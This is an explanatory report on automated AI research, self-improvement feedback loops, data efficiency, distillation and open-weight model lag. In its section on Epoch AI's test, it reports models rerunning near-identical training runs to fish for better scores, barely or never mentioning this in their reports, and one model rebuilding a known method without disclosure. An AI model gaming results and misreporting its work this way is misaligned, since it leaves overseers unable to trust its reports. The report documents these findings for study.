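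Reed thinks automated researchers would remain weak at work like discovering new learning methods. Some of the work on data looks easier to automate. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training text came from changes that automated researchers could test by training models on different text and comparing the results. Patel has long argued that poor learning limits today's models, but he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

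### A test of whether models can invent a training method

Epoch AI tested this ability directly in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The team gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO had been published too recently for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet access.

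Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its version made training much slower, and for the same running time it achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its report at all. People would therefore have to check such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

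Newer models already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it without disclosing this, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Since neither fully matched the original, Owen and Bye conclude that models still have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This evidence comes from a single task, however, and they also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

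An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found a similar weakness. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the papers' original authors. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that better agents might still have to wait for computing power or for data from real experiments.

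But AI can speed up research without inventing new methods. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the effect was much larger than he had expected, and that this makes both early automation and an intelligence explosion more likely.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Faster research leads to lasting acceleration only if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one by enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition as a product of three effects: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Each effect is measured as the percentage change in the result when the cause increases by 1%. With computing power fixed, progress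 accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. If the product is below 1, progress gradually slows because new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

They applied this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, so the loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, so 9% may already be too low.

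The estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvements became more valuable as companies used more compute. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would barely grow, so such improvements would be worth less. Davidson illustrates this with an invented example in which a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at today's scale, but by a factor of only 1.1 at the scale where researchers discovered it.

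Davidson measures the returns to research as

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

In his simplest model, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In September he thought that scale-dependent improvements might halve *r* and so prevent an explosion. By November he expected only a small effect, since companies probably compare their methods every few months.

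Even a small correction can matter near the threshold. Davidson's imaginary company measured a 3.3-fold yearly gain that would have been 2.5-fold with constant compute. If research inputs triple each year, *r* is log 3.3 ÷ log 3, or about 1.1, before the correction and 0.83 after it. Uncertainty about the real rate matters more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. Davidson wants companies to publish what their new methods achieve with the previous year's compute, which would narrow this range.

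Even if algorithms improve faster and faster, the acceleration might not spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI surpasses people at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each result, but lacks the data to become equally good at other practical jobs. Training efficiency would then improve at an increasing rate, while the wider economy would speed up much less.

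## Who gains when less data is needed

If algorithms keep improving, AI developers will need less data for each task. This could help a start-up with a few thousand medical scans compete with a company that has millions, but the larger company would keep some of its advantage because it can use the better algorithms too.

### The access and performance effects

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance because it takes less data. The performance effect is that a given amount of data yields better performance, which helps anyone who already has data.

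Suppose a system's error rate depends on its number of training samples, *d*, as

$$\text{error} = d^{-0.25}$$

Suppose a large firm has 100 million samples, a small one has 10,000, and each firm's error is proportional to its number of samples raised to the power −0.25. The exponent is invented, but measured curves often have this general shape. If a new algorithm makes each sample as useful as 16 were before, both firms' errors halve, because 16^(−0.25) = 0.5.

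| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Error before | 1% | 10% |
| Error after | 0.5% | 5% |
| Tasks per mistake before | 100 | 10 |
| Tasks per mistake after | 200 | 20 |

The gap in error rates halves, from 9 percentage points to 4.5, but the large firm still has the better product. The small firm would need a 10,000-fold improvement to match even the large firm's original 1%.

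Customers may care more about how many tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. By that measure the gap doubles, from 90 tasks to 180. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about systems that are already close to perfect. A small gain in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, lets a system complete about ten times as many tasks before its first error.

Some products, such as self-driving cars, have little value until they reach a certain standard. If a product in the example needs an error rate of 6% or less, the gain in data efficiency lets the small firm qualify and compete with the large one. If it needs 0.6% or less, the gain lets only the large firm qualify, and that firm has the market to itself.

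A large firm usually also has more customers and products to benefit from an improvement. If better recommendations raise sales by 5%, a shop with sales of $10 billion gains $500 million, while one with sales of $10 million gains $500,000. In a winner-take-all market, where nearly everyone picks the best product, the leading firm keeps nearly all the customers because the firms stay in the same order.

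All of this assumes that both firms can use the new algorithm. A company that keeps it secret gains more. Gundlach and colleagues point out that even an improvement that everyone knows about favours the largest developers if its benefit grows with training compute.

### Improvements that act like extra data

Some improvements act more like giving every firm the same amount of extra data than like multiplying the data each firm has. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this may be true of simulated data and of transfer learning, where a firm starts from a model already trained on other data.

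Suppose a free pretrained model is worth a million samples to each firm in the example. The small firm then has the equivalent of 1.01 million samples, and its error falls from 10% to 3.2%. The large firm has the equivalent of 101 million, and its error stays at about 1%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to about 2.2. A free model can therefore help competition much more than an algorithm that multiplies everyone's effective data by the same factor, if the model's training is relevant to the task.

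The access effect is clearest where nobody could collect much data. Few texts survive in some ancient languages, so translation programs for them must learn from very little text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

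Needing less data can also make products less reliable. With the sixteen-fold improvement, the small firm could reach its old error rate with 625 samples instead of 10,000. A situation that occurs once in 1,000 cases would appear about ten times in the larger collection, but more than half the time it would not appear in the smaller one at all. Tucker and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately include unusual cases in their tests.

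It is hard to say whether firms would then want more data or less. Tucker and colleagues argue that extra data becomes less valuable when an improvement acts like adding a fixed amount of data, and more valuable when it acts like multiplying the data a firm already has. The claim about multiplying doesn't hold for every relationship between data and value. In the example, doubling the small firm's data lowers its error by 1.6 percentage points before the sixteen-fold improvement and by only 0.8 points after it. But if the firm earns money in proportion to the number of tasks it completes per mistake, doubling the data adds 1.9 tasks per mistake before the improvement and 3.8 after it.

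Data efficiency affects privacy. If extra data becomes more valuable, firms have more reason to collect it. If it becomes less valuable, they may collect less, but they can infer more from the data they already hold, such as whether a customer is pregnant, and may be more reluctant to delete it.

### Which input is scarce

Data protects a firm from competition only if its rivals can't obtain or replace it. In board games, self-play shifted the advantage from those who owned records of human games to those who could pay for the computation. More efficient programs such as KataGo later reduced the computation needed, so more people could afford it.

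*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to measure what separates one developer from another. It uses each model's training compute, release date, developer and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Methods mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others.

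Data could still matter at the frontier despite these results. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, so a developer that trains on more text also counts as using more compute, and one with better text appears more efficient. Outside estimates of training compute can also be too high, as they have been for Anthropic, so compute may explain less than these results suggest.

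Spending also suggests that compute is the bigger barrier. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), leading laboratories will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Reddit, by contrast, told investors in 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. It has made deals with both Google and OpenAI, so such contracts raise the cost of entering the market without giving either buyer a lead over the other.

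Private user data is harder for a newcomer to get, whatever price it offers. A search engine learns from what people type and click, so it needs users before it can collect such data. The US court in the Google search monopoly case treated this data as an advantage for Google, and in September 2025 it ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that firms controlling important inputs to AI might restrict access to them to limit competition.

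Practice tasks written by experts also favour companies that can pay for them. Tucker and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it might become worthwhile to pay doctors and lawyers to label data. But purchased data can leak. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) reports that hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, one of the suppliers, in April 2026. A rival can also get some of the data's benefit by putting questions to the finished model.

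### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible answer. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the student learns from all three numbers instead of a single correct word. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash.

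A rival that pays to use a model normally sees only the text the model produces, not these probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes most of today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data. The rival collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model to predict them.

Training on the output of a rival's model can be far cheaper than hiring experts. If one company pays specialists $100 per worked solution, and a model trained on their work can write one for 50 cents, a million solutions would cost that company $100 million and a rival using the model $500,000.

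Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the total for MiniMax and Moonshot at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports a later accusation that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June.

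These amounts are small compared with the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, but large compared with what developers use after pretraining. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of examples after pretraining. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses distillation to explain why followers catch up so quickly. He argues that a rival can extract data through a model's public interface, but not the settings, training tricks and design details behind the model. If those details drove most progress, followers would be further behind than they are, so he concludes that data must be the main driver of progress.

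### How far behind the followers are

Many of the followers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so researchers can easily measure their progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, so the lag has shown no clear trend since 2024.

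Other measurements from 2026 mostly agree. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its Capabilities Index, and Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Followers are further behind in some skills, including computer security (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and reasoning about furniture assembly, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months.

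Public tests may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that open models trail closed ones by almost twice as much on private tests as on public ones. But private tests often run open models through outside providers, and a provider that runs a model badly would exaggerate the gap.

Followers therefore catch up within months, or at worst in well under a year. For Patel's explanation to hold, distillation must also be powerful enough to let them catch up that quickly. Epoch AI gives results for DeepSeek-R1 and for smaller Qwen models distilled from it, on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA).

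| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Performance on the easier mathematics test holds up well after distillation, even in a tiny model, but performance on the harder test and the science questions does not. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. That would narrow the gap in resources but not close it, because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

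Distillation also can't replace training a model on its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that such training produces the real jumps in ability, while distilled text mostly gives a model a good start. Its writer works at Zyphra, a company that also distils from other models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate, supports the argument.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough limit on how much of open models' progress distillation could explain. In a sample of 19 open reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year after adjusting for how well each model's pretrained version predicted text. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the progress therefore seems to have come from something other than better text prediction, such as reinforcement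 learning, distillation after pretraining or longer reasoning. The limit isn't strict because developers can also add distilled text to pretraining.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called the practice the "critical core" of those companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But in April, Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, had told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be even the main factor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's contribution to Chinese AI as a whole.

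### Other ways to catch up

Patel's argument is weakest in assuming that training methods are hard to copy. A rival can't get them from a model's answers, but it can often get them elsewhere. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, including GRPO. Several competitors produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first. Although DeepMind had released little information about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

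People also take methods with them when they change jobs, and Toner points out that an important training secret may fit into a single sentence. Other methods are stolen. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

Some followers may start from another follower's work. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports the view that DeepSeek supplies a strong pretrained model for free, and that other Chinese companies only have to improve it. A free model of this kind helps firms with little data most.

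Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leading companies can copy their followers too, and even a company that learned a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run. But a lag of three or four months leaves enough time for such a run.

The short lag is weak evidence that data drives progress, because methods spread quickly too. Patel and Han's comparison of training texts and model designs is better evidence, although it covers only small models. There would be a more direct test if the leading companies stopped offering their best models to the public. Distillation from those models would become much harder, but methods would still spread as people changed jobs and published papers. If the lag then grew a great deal, Patel's explanation would look much stronger.

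A distilled model isn't necessarily weaker than the model it learned from. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the computer-security skills of the open model GLM 5.1. Interconnects adds that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

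A company that pays for expensive data therefore gets only a temporary advantage. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers benefit from the competition. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot where most customers want the best model available.

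### Attackers and defenders

Lower data requirements also help people who want to do harm. Tucker and colleagues point out that deepfakes would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of video. A system from 2019 needed as few as 32 frames. But most attackers never train a model themselves, so they benefit mainly when a follower releases one they can download.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier Claude models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a Claude model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

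Defenders can use the best closed models during this interval to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Once a comparable open model is released, its developer can't monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw it, and users can often reverse its safety training. Open models are also cheaper. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

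Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has a tool that finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. If defenders fix a share *a* of the flaws they find before an attack, the number that attackers can use is on average

$$100 \times p \times (1 - a\,p)$$

If better AI raises *p* from 50% to 90% for both sides, the number of usable flaws falls from 25 to 9 when defenders fix everything they find. When they fix only 30% in time, the number rises from about 43 to 66. The improvement therefore makes an organisation safer only if it fixes enough of the flaws it finds in time.

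Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.
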